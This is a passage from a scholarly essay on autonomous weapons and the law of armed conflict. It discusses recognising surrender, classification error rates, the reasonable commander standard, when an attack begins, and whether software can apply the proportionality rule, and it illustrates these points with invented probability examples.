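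A small drone hovering ten metres above the trench fits neither description. It is close enough to detect what the infantryman detects, and if it fails to, that may be because someone chose poor sensors for it. The duty to choose weapons that minimise harm does not clearly apply, since its wording covers harm to civilians, not to surrendering soldiers. The ICRC relies instead on the ban on denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. It argues that using weapons that cannot recognise surrender or incapacity may breach that ban, particularly in swarms or otherwise on a large scale. Sparrow is more hesitant, because the user may sincerely wish the weapon could spare people. He thinks the answer depends on whether the ban forbids only deliberate denial of quarter or also requires armies to preserve the chance to surrender.

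Soldiers also misread surrender, sometimes because they are careless or do not try. Sparrow accepts this and describes three possible standards for a machine: the actual record of soldiers, the performance of soldiers who make every reasonable effort, and near perfection. He does not choose between them. *Beyond the Ban*, by Trabucco and Heller, also compares autonomous weapons with human soldiers. Matching the average soldier would be enough if the only aim were to avoid adding to wrongful deaths, but the standard would then allow for errors that soldiers make through carelessness. "Should be recognized" in Article 41 fits the standard of reasonable effort better.

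Unlike a frightened soldier, a machine has no life to lose, so it can wait until the other side's intentions are plain. This argument is closely associated with the American roboticist Ronald Arkin. The advantage is real, but an army has to be willing to use it, because while the machine waits, the target may escape or fire on the troops the machine was meant to protect. Sparrow considers a rule that machines may attack only units that are actively firing, and points out that enemy troops would soon learn to stop firing whenever a machine came within range, as they would be entitled to do. The rule would also prevent machines from attacking troops who were dug in or on the move.

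Sparrow also considers radio beacons for signalling surrender. They might suit ships, aircraft and armoured units, but militias would not have them, and a soldier whose beacon had broken could not surrender to a machine. He prefers to confine the weapons to kinds of warfare in which the signals of surrender are simple. A tank crew that wants to give up typically turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and stands on or beside the vehicle, which a machine might plausibly recognise. Surrender is hardest to recognise when infantry are fighting in a city or jungle.

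### Errors the attacker expects

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that a commander can lawfully use a weapon knowing that it will mistake some civilians for combatants. Its example is an attack on an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians among the staff. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would recognise uniforms well but weapons less well, mistaking mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols, and would probably kill three to five of the civilians. The article supposes that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. It concludes that using the drone would be lawful, and that choosing the bomb instead would be illegal because the drone would do less harm.

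One objection is that the drone selects the cleaner as a target, whereas the bomb kills her because she is near one. The article answers that only people carry out attacks, and that the commander has directed this attack at the command centre. The ICRC, by contrast, treats every selection and engagement of a specific person as an attack, which would make the strike on the cleaner an attack on a civilian. Bruun and colleagues record a related disagreement over whether the "specific military objective" at which an attacker must direct a weapon can be a class of targets or must be a single target.

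It would be strange to require the bomb for the cleaner's protection, so the comparison supports using the drone in this case, but only because the attacker could lawfully have destroyed the whole building. If the commander releases the same drone into a shopping street that could not lawfully be bombed, the comparison no longer applies. The people the drone shoots for carrying mops are civilians whom the commander expected it to select, and the example gives no reason to treat their deaths as incidental.

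### Measured accuracy

Classification can be tested, but a single accuracy figure is not much use. Suppose a weapon correctly matches 90 per cent of fighters and wrongly matches 2 per cent of civilians. In a town with 20 fighters among 1,000 people, it will match 18 fighters and about 20 civilians. It classifies nearly 98 per cent of the people correctly, yet more than half of those it would strike are civilians. In a trench system with 980 soldiers and 20 civilians, the same weapon would match 882 soldiers and probably no civilians. Testers therefore cannot apply a figure from one setting to another without knowing who is present there.

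Recent publications on both sides make confident claims about recognition with little measurement to support them. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (December 2025) states that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform. It cites a 2016 think-tank report and a 2020 law article, and gives no error rate from the field. The ICRC's 2026 paper states that an autonomous weapon cannot reliably interpret ambiguous gestures of surrender, and cites a philosophical argument by Sparrow from 2015. Neither paper supports its claim with results from Ukraine or any other current war.

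Casualty reports cannot easily show how reliably an autonomous weapon identifies targets, because nobody can tell a machine's error from an operator's without knowing how far a person was involved in the attack. The ICRC points out that a weapon will also be less reliable in war than in peacetime tests, because the enemy will try to hack, deceive and confuse it.

### Recognising a person as a person

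In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre describes an Afghan girl who circled his sniper team while herding goats and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The team did not shoot her. Devitt retells the story and notes that a weapon programmed to kill might legally have targeted her. If so, the weapon would have classified her correctly, because she was helping the enemy to fight, but the snipers also took into account that she was a child.

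"Recognition" can mean this kind of acknowledgement as well as correct classification. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that killing requires such acknowledgement, and the American philosopher Peter Asaro had made a related case in 2012. The argument is that nobody may take a life unless someone who can understand what a life is worth has considered whether to take it, and that a machine cannot understand this. If a machine selects the victim, nobody has considered whether to kill that person, and the victim dies as an object that fitted a pattern. Heyns thought this might be a decisive objection to the weapons even if they saved lives overall.

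The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which ordinary warfare calls into question. Gunners shell trenches without seeing anyone in them, and a soldier who fires in panic or hatred hardly honours the victim's dignity. A defender can answer that someone at least decided to shell that trench and the people in it. But a person who activates an autonomous weapon over the same trench for ten minutes has made almost the same decision. The argument is stronger against a weapon that searches a wide area for hours, because its user may have had no particular people in mind.

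The rules on distinction do not expressly demand acknowledgement of this kind. Article 41 uses the word "recognized", but it requires the attacker to recognise only that a person is out of the fight. An enemy soldier who is still fighting may be attacked without anyone reflecting on his individual life. The ICRC bases its legal case against anti-personnel weapons mainly on the risk of hitting protected people, and treats ethical concerns as separate from and additional to the legal requirements. It also attributes the ban on anti-personnel mines to experience of their indiscriminate effects, which are failures of classification.

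Asaro disagrees, arguing that distinction, proportionality and the human rights to life and due process implicitly require human judgement. This is a version of the assessment claim and faces the same difficulty, because a duty to distinguish does not by itself settle who or what may do the distinguishing. Sparrow, who writes only about ethics, suggests a more specific argument but leaves open how plausible it is. Perhaps an attacker owes reasonable precautions to each person whose life is at stake, and not just a general effort to keep wrongful deaths low. If so, calculating before launch that a weapon will seldom strike a surrendered soldier would not be enough, because nobody would have taken any care over the particular soldier it did strike. If the law imposed this duty, it would also condemn much long-range shelling, in which nobody checks whether any individual soldier has surrendered,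 and armies have never fought as if the law required such checks.

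## Foresight: what an attacker must expect before the attack

The ban on excessive civilian harm requires an attacker to make a calculation before launch. Gunners who shell a depot make it for a target and time they have chosen, but a person who activates an autonomous weapon has to make it for targets, places and times that will depend on what the weapon's sensors detect later.

### Judging an attack by what the attacker could expect

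The proportionality rule concerns harm "expected" and advantage "anticipated", so foresight here means the estimate of both that an attacker makes, or ought to make, before the attack. Anyone who reviews the attack later must work out what the attacker could have known at the time and disregard what came to light afterwards. When Germany ratified the Protocol, it declared that a commander's decision must not be judged on hindsight.

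The usual test for what an attacker must expect comes from the trial of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo from 1992 to 1994. In *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), judges of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) held that the question was whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, who made reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers often call this the reasonable commander standard.

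The formula puts the reasonable person in the commander's position. It therefore protects commanders who lacked information, but not those who left a report unread, because a reasonable person would have read it. The actual casualties do not decide whether an attack was disproportionate. In one of the shellings of Sarajevo, half of the victims were soldiers. According to the ICTY's summary, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the judges still found the attack disproportionate, because anyone planning it would clearly have expected excessive harm to civilians.

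An older ruling gave the commander more leeway. In autumn 1944, the German general Lothar Rendulic withdrew his army from Finland into the Norwegian province of Finnmark. Expecting Soviet troops to follow, he had most of the population removed and the houses, bridges and ports destroyed. The Soviet pursuit was smaller than he expected. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg later tried him for wanton destruction, and the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) reprints its reasoning. The judges accepted that, in retrospect, the destruction might well have been militarily unnecessary. But they held that they had to judge the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time". Rendulic knew that the Soviets had ships and open land routes, he had little information about their plans, and cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible. The tribunal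 acquitted him on this charge.

The Rendulic ruling concerned the destruction of property, not proportionality. The Nuremberg judges stressed "honest judgment", whereas the *Galić* formula requires a reasonable one, so a sincere but careless belief might meet the first standard but not the second. Later archival research has cast serious doubt on whether Rendulic believed that the destruction was necessary.

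The same tribunal was much stricter about ignorance. It held that a general in charge of occupied territory could not excuse himself by saying he had not read the reports sent to him, or that they were incomplete, because he should have asked for more. Those reports concerned crimes by his troops, but the reasoning also fits a commander who activates an autonomous weapon without finding out what its target profile responds to. The ICRC derives a comparable duty from the rules on precautions. Planners must do everything feasible to obtain the information they need to assess the consequences of an attack, and must keep it up to date until launch. They must also count indirect harm, such as illness after a strike cuts off a town's water, if it is reasonably foreseeable and the attack causes it, however distant in time or place.

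### The war crime requires knowledge

The Rome Statute criminalises fewer attacks than the Protocol prohibits. Article 8(2)(b)(iv) punishes a person who intentionally launches an attack "in the knowledge" that it will cause harm clearly excessive in relation to the overall military advantage, as Norway's former Judge Advocate General explains in a lecture (Dahl (2017), in *ICC Statute Article 8(2)(b)(iv)*). The Protocol's rule also covers harm that the attacker did not foresee but a reasonable person could have expected, and the excess need not be clear. A commander who carelessly overlooks a crowded market beside a depot can therefore break the Protocol's rule without committing this crime.

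In *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability*, Corn (2024) observes that war crimes concerning decisions to attack are almost always defined by conduct rather than result, although critics commonly cite an attack's results as proof of a crime.

A footnote in the *Elements of Crimes*, in which the International Criminal Court's member states spell out each offence, covers the crime of launching an attack that would cause clearly excessive incidental harm. As an exception to the usual rule, the accused must personally have made the value judgement that the harm would be clearly excessive, and judges must evaluate that judgement on the information available to the accused at the time. The footnote sets a condition for punishing someone, not a duty to make the judgement, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that the law presupposes a human assessor. Read literally,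 it would even help a user who left the weighing to software and never formed a view, since that user would lack the state of mind the crime requires.

The ICTY's test was somewhat wider. The prosecution had to prove that the accused launched the attack wilfully, knowing of circumstances that created an expectation of excessive casualties. When dealing with attacks on civilians, the judges read "wilfully" to include recklessness, which means accepting that a result may happen without being certain it will. They excluded ordinary negligence and lack of foresight. On that reading, a user who activates a weapon knowing that civilian lorries might trigger it could be reckless, but a user who never thought about civilian lorries would not be, even though the Protocol required users to consider them.

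### When an attack begins

Someone launches a loitering munition at noon, and it strikes a vehicle at six. If the attack began at noon, its lawfulness depends on what that person could expect then. If it began at six, the relevant information includes what the munition's sensors detected just before the strike, which perhaps no one saw.

The ICRC acknowledges that views on this differ. Lawyers also disagree about whether five strikes by one weapon are five attacks or one. In the ICRC's view, the weapon carries out a separate attack each time it selects and engages a particular person or object, and all these attacks begin when the user activates it. The user must therefore assess at that moment whether "any and all possible strikes" would be lawful, whoever or whatever may trigger them, over the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, and must allow for all reasonably foreseeable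 changes during that period.

The ICRC gives two grounds for choosing activation as the relevant date. One is that people must make the legal assessments and can make them only before activation, because afterwards the weapon selects and engages targets without them. This would be circular as an argument for human assessment, because it assumes that a person must assess the attack. Somebody like Jensen, who rejects that assumption, has no reason to accept what follows from it. The ICRC can properly use this ground only to fix the date for readers who already share the assumption.

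A weaker premise also supports treating activation as the start of the attack. Nearly everyone accepts the duty-bearer claim, that the rules bind people, and Article 57 requires people to refrain from deciding to launch an unlawful attack. If the attack began only when the sensors found a match, nobody would be deciding to launch it at that moment, and the duty would never apply. Activation is the last point at which a person can still refrain. This argument needs only the duty-bearer claim, so it is not circular, but it also proves less. Jensen could agree that the user's duty falls at noon and say that the user fulfils it by choosing a weapon that will do the analysis properly at six.

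The ICRC also argues from a comparison with mines. Under a 1996 treaty, Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, several rules that normally govern attacks apply from the moment soldiers lay a mine, not when somebody steps on it. The comparison is apt because the person who lays a mine has no later chance to choose a victim. But it is limited because states wrote this rule for mines and similar devices. This could mean that they saw activation as the natural starting point, or that they needed a special rule because the general law did not contain one.

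The ICRC's definition also oddly implies that if the munition finds nothing and returns to base, there was apparently no attack, because there was no strike. Yet the user did the same thing at noon as they would have done before a strike. Whether an attack began at noon would then depend on events at six, although the user has to apply the test at noon. It would be simpler to say that activation launches an attack whether or not a strike follows. The duty to assess possible strikes already has that effect in practice.

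Fixing the date at activation does not settle how early a person may make the assessment. Boulanin and colleagues point out that autonomous weapons let people decide on force further in advance than other weapons do, based on assumptions about future circumstances. They leave open how far in advance people may make the required evaluations.

### How the risk grows with time and area

An invented example can illustrate the effect of waiting. A weapon watches a road for military lorries. On average, four civilian vehicles an hour pass at random, and each has a 1 per cent chance of matching the target profile. The weapon strikes at every match and has enough ammunition to continue.

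Wrongful strikes then occur at an average rate of 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 an hour. For independent random events at this rate, the chance that none occurs in *t* hours is exp(−0.04*t*), so the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.04*t*), or about 4 per cent after one hour, 21 per cent after six hours and 62 per cent after 24 hours. The chance rises because the weapon encounters more civilians over time, even though its accuracy stays the same.

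The same formula gives the chance of at least one wrongful strike when the circumstances change:

| Invented circumstances | 1 hour | 6 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One road, 4 civilian vehicles an hour, 1% match | 4% | 21% | 62% |
| Four such roads | 15% | 62% | 98% |
| One road, 40 vehicles an hour as civilians flee | 33% | 91% | over 99% |
| One road, 4 vehicles an hour, 0.1% match | 0.4% | 2% | 9% |

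Watching four roads for six hours carries the same risk as watching one road for 24, so a user can cover more roads at the same risk by shortening the watch. With a profile ten times better, the risk for a whole day falls to 9 per cent, still more than twice the risk of using the worse profile for an hour. The row for fleeing civilians shows why the user must consider how traffic might change. Someone who counted four vehicles an hour on a quiet morning, and knew that an assault on the next town would start at noon, could not reasonably expect the traffic to stay the same.

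The ICRC wants a treaty to limit the duration, area and scale of these weapons' use, and to confine them to situations without civilians, so that the user can make this assessment. Limits on time and area reduce the number of civilians the weapon encounters. In the original example, the chance of two or more wrongful strikes within 24 hours is about 25 per cent. Limiting the weapon to one strike would remove that risk but do little to prevent the first mistake. Keeping all civilians off the road would reduce every figure in the table to zero.

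States have used such limits for more than a century. In 1907 they agreed that certain naval contact mines must become harmless once the user lost control of them, and the 1996 treaty on landmines includes requirements for fencing, monitoring and limited working lives.

The ICRC describes an attack as indiscriminate where civilian vehicles "could reasonably be expected" to trigger strikes. It therefore does not seem to mean literally its demand that users ensure the lawfulness of every possible strike. That would rule out the weapon in the example even if it were used for only one minute, when the chance of a wrongful strike is about one in 1,500. A user who faces a 62 per cent chance of striking a civilian vehicle should surely expect it, but lawyers could disagree about a 4 per cent chance, and neither the ICRC nor the Protocol gives a figure.

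Repeated missions also make criminal knowledge harder to assess. A commander who orders 100 separate one-hour missions on similar roads can be 96 per cent confident that any given mission will pass without a wrongful strike. Yet the chance of at least one wrongful strike in the series is about 98 per cent. Whether the commander knew that "the attack" would hit civilians therefore depends on whether the attack is each mission or the whole series. Even if the attack is the whole series, the prosecution would have to show that the expected harm was clearly excessive.

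### Opaque models, changing models and swarms

The formula assumes that the errors are independent, and they may not be. The 1 per cent might arise because one local make of dairy lorry always matches the profile and no other vehicle does. If villagers flee in twenty of those lorries, the weapon may strike all twenty. The user could have predicted almost nothing about that hour from the average, even though it was correct.

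This is why the ICRC wants users to understand what sets a weapon off. It considers an attack indiscriminate if the user does not know whether anything other than enemy military vehicles could trigger a strike, and it compares using a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain to "blind firing". The concern is greatest with machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data instead of rules written by an engineer. Even experts may not be able to tell why such software produces a given output, and some systems could continue to change after activation. In a swarm, many units respond to one another and can together behave in ways that no single unit would alone, so predictions must rest on probability distributions tied to the expected surroundings. The ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of such systems, and concludes that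 they would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and so unlawful in any use. Boulanin and colleagues likewise consider that using a weapon whose effects people cannot sufficiently foresee would most likely be unlawful.

Armies already rely on statistical expectation. Gunners do not know where each shell will land, but they know how widely shells scatter around the point of aim, and the law accepts an estimate based on that pattern. An objection to probability distributions as such would therefore rule out most artillery. The important questions are how well anyone knows the distribution and whether it will hold in the next place. The scatter of shells depends on a few measurable things, such as range, wind and barrel wear, and the shells fall around a point that somebody chose. A classifier's mistakes can fall anywhere in the search area, and they depend on what is there, including anything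 the enemy has placed to deceive it.

Mines are a poor precedent for defending unpredictable weapons. A soldier who lays one often has little idea who will step on it three years later, and most states eventually decided that restricting anti-personnel mines was not enough and banned them. The ban does not cover anti-vehicle mines, which suggests that states did not object to relying on statistical expectation in itself.

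Not knowing how a model works does not by itself prevent a user from foreseeing what it will do, either. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone explained how it worked, because they had seen what it did. A user can likewise have good reason to rely on a fixed model that passed suitable tests, though the tests must be large. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 would trigger a strike, testers need about 3,000 independent encounters without an error. The vehicles and conditions in those tests must be like those the weapon will meet.

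American policy has relied heavily on this kind of evidence. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) describe how the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons required realistic trials and rigorous verification of hardware and software. They call justified trust in a system's performance a form of indirect control, unlike direct control, such as an operator's ability to override the machine. They also quote American delegates in Geneva, who argued that operators exercise little judgement when they approve strikes by reflex, and that "judgment can be implemented through the use of automation".

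Tests cannot show that the next road resembles the test range, so the user also needs some understanding of the weapon. The ICRC itself makes a comparison with guided bombs. A user who knows that a bomb follows a laser can foresee that smoke may defeat it, and does not need to explain every movement of its fins. That example supports a duty to know the conditions in which a weapon fails, but not a general duty to be able to explain each output. The ICRC's proposed treaty would go further and prohibit weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

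The case is much stronger against a model that changes after activation, because the weapon that strikes may no longer behave like the one that passed the tests. The ICRC adds that states must repeat their legal review when a change in a weapon's functioning affects how it selects or engages targets, and nobody could repeat that review during an attack. Swarms are an intermediate case, because testing a single drone reveals little about how fifty will act together, but an army could in principle test all fifty and use them only in surroundings like those of the tests.

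### Whether a machine's forecast is foresight

Software can also produce the estimate itself, by forecasting how many civilians will be near a target or how far a blast will reach. In one sense of the word, such software has foresight. *Responsible AI for Security Applications and in Armed Conflict* (Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues, 2022) includes a definition by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who described intelligence as what enables an entity to function "appropriately and with foresight in its environment". Nilsson applied this definition to people, animals and some machines, and placed smart cameras at the primitive end of that range.

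The legal test uses "expect" in a different sense. The *Galić* formula depends on what a reasonably well-informed person could have expected, and a forecast is part of the information available to that person. The law does not require planners to calculate the harm themselves. A planner who reads a forecast of civilian harm before activating the weapon, and has good reason to trust it, can adopt it as an expectation, just as a ship's captain who reads a computer-generated storm warning expects a storm.

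If a weapon activated at noon calculates a forecast at six, no person sees that forecast, so it cannot be part of what anyone expected when launching the attack. It can still protect civilians, for example if the weapon holds fire whenever the predicted harm exceeds a limit. The user may take that safeguard into account at noon, but only with evidence that it works. The user then foresees how the weapon will behave, but not the circumstances of each strike. Jensen and the ICRC would disagree about whether that is enough, as they would over the captain who relies on tests of the ship's gun.

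Models might well predict harm better than people do. This is easy to believe for blast and fragments, which obey stable physical laws, but harder for whether a family will come home early. If a model did prove better, the reasonable-commander standard would probably require more of commanders who had it. A commander who ignored a reliable warning of heavy civilian casualties would hardly be making reasonable use of the available information. The stored forecast would also make it difficult to claim later that nobody expected the casualties.

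Lawyers must disregard the results of a single attack when they judge it, but those results are needed to find out which forecasts are reliable. One strike cannot show whether a forecast of a 10 per cent risk was accurate. That takes a record of many strikes, to check whether such forecasts come true about one time in ten. The record then becomes part of the information available for the next attack, so a commander whose weapons have already hit two dairy lorries cannot call a strike on a third unforeseeable.

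## Weighing civilian harm against military advantage

Judging whether an attack is proportionate requires forecasting civilian deaths, estimating what the attack will achieve, and deciding whether the deaths would be excessive for that gain. Armies already use software for the first step, and the dispute about machines and proportionality is mostly about the other two.

### The comparison step by step

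The attacker first estimates the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects. This includes foreseeable indirect harm but not harm to enemy fighters. Schmitt and Thurnher also count people whose status is in doubt, because they apply the presumption of civilian status to this estimate as well as to the choice of target. Making the estimate already involves some weighing, since the Protocol gives no method for combining two deaths, nine injuries and a ruined bakery into one total.

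The attacker then estimates the military advantage. The ICRC takes "concrete and direct" to mean that the advantage must be substantial and relatively close, which excludes speculative gains. The advantage of destroying a bridge just before an enemy column crosses it would qualify, but a hope that the bombing might one day weaken the enemy's resolve would not.

The military advantage of attacking a target depends on the circumstances at the time. In an example from Schmitt and Thurnher, an attack on a command post gains more early in a war than when the enemy is in disarray and close to defeat. Likewise, destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops gains more than destroying one far from the front. Lawyers also disagree about what counts as military advantage. Some include the safety of the attacker's own forces, but Schmitt and Thurnher consider that under the rules on precautions.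 With an uncrewed weapon, the question is whether the machine's survival counts.

Another old disagreement is about how much of an operation to count when assessing military advantage. Eleven states, including Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, emphasise that the advantage is that of the attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, provided the attack has definite limits. For example, a force that launches several loitering munitions at radars as part of an attack on an air-defence system may assess the advantage of each strike in light of that larger attack. If the strikes are unrelated, the force must assess the advantage of each one separately.

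Finally, the attacker decides whether the harm would be excessive in relation to the advantage. An attack is not unlawful simply because it kills more civilians than soldiers. Schmitt and Thurnher find no accepted definition of "excessive" in the law. Their only general guidance is that the law tolerates more expected harm as the reasonably anticipated advantage grows.

### Comparing things that share no unit

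Deaths, destroyed tanks and hours gained can all be counted, but no unit measures both human life and military advantage. Philosophers call such values incommensurable. The military lawyer William Fenrick, whom Wagner quotes, concluded that no "reasonably exact proportionality equation" between the two quantities is possible because they are dissimilar. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the ICTY's prosecutor also found it hard to weigh the value of innocent lives against capturing a military objective.

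People can still compare things that share no unit of measurement. No single scale measures both singing and cooking, but a superb singer is plainly better at singing than a bad cook is at cooking. Similarly, killing forty people in a market to destroy one parked lorry is plainly excessive, while few would call one civilian death excessive in an attack that stops a rocket battery from firing on a crowded town. In cases between these extremes, competent people disagree even when they accept the same facts. Experiments with officers and lawyers have begun to measure how widely they disagree.

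Lawyers also call proportionality a standard rather than a rule in the narrow sense. A speed limit is a rule because it is fully specified before anyone starts driving, whereas a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard because the driver, and perhaps later a court, must work out what it requires on an icy road at night. In 2020, Firlej and Taeihagh thought that autonomous weapons were particularly unlikely to manage "standard-based" assessments of proportionality, but said this could not be settled without evidence about particular systems.

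An ordinary program needs its criteria before it runs. Anyone who programs a weapon to apply proportionality must therefore replace the standard with a rule, at least for the length of the mission. The rule gives quick and consistent answers, but some will be wrong because nobody can foresee every case when writing it.

### The exchange-rate argument

The case against computing proportionality can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

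1. The law supplies no exchange rate between civilian harm and military advantage.
2. Any program that applies the proportionality rule needs such a rate.
3. Choosing the rate is a value judgement.
4. The right rate varies with the context.
5. Therefore no program can apply the rule.

The choice of rate can determine whether an attack is allowed. In an invented example, planners expect an attack to kill three civilians and score its military advantage at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A program multiplies the expected deaths by the rate and bars the attack if the result exceeds the advantage. At a rate of 0.1, the result is 0.3, so the attack may go ahead. At a rate of 0.3, the result is 0.9, so the program bars it.

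The lower weight would allow up to six deaths for this target, and the higher one only two. An attack certain to kill exactly three people would therefore be proportionate under the lower weight but not under the higher one. Neither the forecast nor the Protocol determines which weight to use.

The score of 0.6 has the same problem, because somebody has to decide what a score of 1 stands for. If the planners doubled both the weight and every score, every verdict would stay the same, so the weight has no meaning without the scale.

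The formula also involves a choice about risk. An attack that will almost certainly kill three people and an attack with a one-in-ten chance of killing thirty both have three expected deaths, so the program treats them as equal. The Protocol does not specify whether a commander should do the same.

A program can also go wrong by counting the same advantage more than once. Suppose destroying an air-defence system with five radars scores 1, and each civilian death has a weight of 0.1. The program would then allow ten civilian deaths in a single attack on the whole system. If it gives each of five separate strikes the full score, it will allow ten deaths per strike, or fifty in all, for the same gain.

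### Testing the premises

The first premise is true, but it supports both sides. If the law supplies no exact rate, critics cannot fault a program merely for failing to find the correct one. The legal test is reasonableness, which allows a range of acceptable answers. That range has limits, as Wagner accepts when he says that commanders have some but not unlimited discretion. A program would need to stay within the range, and people would still have to decide its limits.

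The second premise is nearly true of people too. A commander who approves a strike on a command post when two civilians are likely to die, but refuses an otherwise identical strike when five are, has a limit somewhere between two and five. An analyst could estimate the commander's rate from a record of a hundred such decisions. But a program's rate exists before the case arises, whereas the commander may have had no rate in mind, may have been inconsistent, and could have changed course on noticing something new.

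A weapon that fires only when it expects no civilian harm still depends on human judgement, even though harm cannot be excessive if there is none. Its sensors give probabilities, so a person has to decide whether, for example, a one-in-200 chance that somebody is asleep in a barn beside the target counts as no expected harm.

A system built with machine learning would still need a rate for weighing civilian deaths against military advantage. Engineers could train a model on commanders' past verdicts without writing down a rate, but the model would still allow more deaths for some targets than for others. Its rate would come from old decisions, including bad ones, and nobody would have chosen it.

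The third premise is also true, but the conclusion does not follow from it. The premise shows that somebody must make a value judgement, and a person can do that in advance. For example, patients sign directives refusing certain treatments in case they later become unconscious. The doctors who follow a directive carry out the patient's value judgement without making their own.

Schmitt and Thurnher propose something similar for weapons. A person would decide how much civilian harm is acceptable for a type of target, say X for a tank, and the weapon would hold fire if its estimate was higher. They concede that choosing X would be very subjective, but point out that the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol leaves commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgment". They argue that it is wrong to demand more of machines than of the people for whom the rule was written.

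Directives cause trouble when patients end up in situations they never imagined. The fourth premise raises the same difficulty for weapons, and it is the hardest of the four to answer.

### Cautious limits and adjustable ones

Schmitt and Thurnher offer two ways of coping with changes in context. The first is to set a very low limit on civilian deaths. They suggest that a limit of one civilian death for destroying an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in a high-intensity war. If at some stage of the war destroying a tank would not justify even one civilian death, the commander would not use a weapon with that fixed limit.

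Low limits on civilian harm have a legal advantage because proportionality forbids some attacks but never requires one, so mistaken strikes raise a legal problem that mistaken refusals do not. A weapon that holds fire because two civilians are near a tank may lose a valuable target, and friendly troops may suffer for it, but its user has not broken the proportionality rule.

The limit must be low enough for the least valuable target that the weapon might strike. In the invented formula with a weight of 0.3, the limit is two deaths if every tank in the area is worth 0.6. But if some tanks have broken down far from the front and are worth only 0.1, the limit that is safe for all of them is 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or one-third of a death. A weapon that cannot tell the two kinds of tank apart must then hold fire whenever a strike is expected to kill even one civilian.

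The second way is to adjust the limit. People could set it just before launch, or change it by radio if the situation changes while the weapon is searching. Schmitt and Thurnher also expect that engineers will eventually build weapons that can adjust the limit themselves, for example by raising it when they detect a concentration of tanks or a tank heading towards the battlefront.

These adjustments rely on signs that a sensor can read, and those signs can mislead. A tank driving away from one battle may be on its way to another where it is badly needed. Tanks gathered in one place may be preparing to attack or awaiting repair. An officer who follows the campaign may know which. Schmitt and Thurnher themselves thought it unlikely that machines would soon make robust assessments of military advantage on their own. They expected people to keep making the proportionality decision by choosing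 where to launch the weapon, how to program it and when to revise its instructions, and they hold those people fully responsible for the result.

On this account, the fourth premise supports the conclusion that a program can apply a limit that people have set if they have good reason to expect the limit to suit every target the weapon may strike. It does not support the broader conclusion that no program can apply the rule. The ICRC would add that a person must have assessed those possible strikes, which raises the dispute about delegation again.

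### Wagner's objection

Wagner takes the opposite view. He argues that nobody can define proportionality in the abstract, that applying it is a qualitative task, and that computers are better at quantitative ones. An autonomous weapon would have to value the advantage, decide how much civilian loss is acceptable, and work out how the two relate in a situation that may keep changing. States have long discussed these elements without agreeing on what they mean, and he thinks it "potentially naïve" to believe that calculation would produce the right answers.

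His distinction between quantitative and qualitative judgements is not enough to establish this. Banks and insurers routinely turn qualitative judgements into numbers, sometimes badly and sometimes well enough. States disagree, so there is no agreed answer for a program to copy, but a lieutenant faces the same difficulty.

Wagner's argument is better on who makes the judgement, and when. A fully autonomous weapon moves the decision from the soldier at the scene to the people who write the software, who must anticipate the circumstances. Wagner doubts there is a single set of proportionality assessments for them to program, because commanders disagree with one another and would certainly disagree with a human rights lawyer.

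He illustrates this with a general who watched two hours of video from another continent and then ordered the destruction of a compound with civilians in it. The general reasoned that insurgents had openly carried weapons in and out, so the civilians should have known the compound was now a legitimate target. This reasoning is at best debatable, since civilians do not lose their protection by staying near fighters. If programmers had modelled the software on the general's judgement, every weapon using it would have repeated the mistake. However, reviewers can inspect a written limit before any attack, which they cannot do with a general's beliefs.

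Wagner concludes that fully autonomous weapons are usable only against remote targets where civilians are very unlikely to be involved. Schmitt and Thurnher's cautious limits lead to much the same restriction whenever the value of the targets is uncertain, as the one-third of a death in the example shows. The two sides differ more about how useful the weapons would be within these limits. Wagner thought in 2012 that the limits would make them ineffective for the large majority of operations. Wagner may be right about fighting in towns, but underrates the uses that navies and air forces already have for such weapons against missiles and radars.

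### The American method for estimating harm

The United States has a detailed procedure for the civilian side of the comparison. It calls this collateral damage estimation, "collateral damage" being the military term for incidental harm to civilians and their property. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) divides it into five levels:

| Level | Name |
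|---|---|
| 1 | Initial analysis |
| 2 | General analysis for precision-guided munitions |
| 3 | Weaponeering analysis (matching munitions to the target) |
| 4 | Refined analysis |
| 5 | Casualty analysis |

Analysts resolve some cases at the first level and take others to the fifth. They use reference tables that give the radius within which each weapon may harm nearby people or objects. At the fifth level they add tables of population density and casualty factors for different kinds of munition. Specialist agencies assess some indirect harm. One models the spread of chemical or radioactive material from a damaged plant, and the Naval Oceanographic Office helps estimate the casualties if a strike breaks a dam.

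The United States and some of its allies still use this method. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) describes a five-day course that teaches the same five levels. Schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands use the same material, as does a NATO centre in Britain. Students also see an accredited program that automates the estimate, but only after the examinations, which do not cover it. None of the lessons is about valuing the target.

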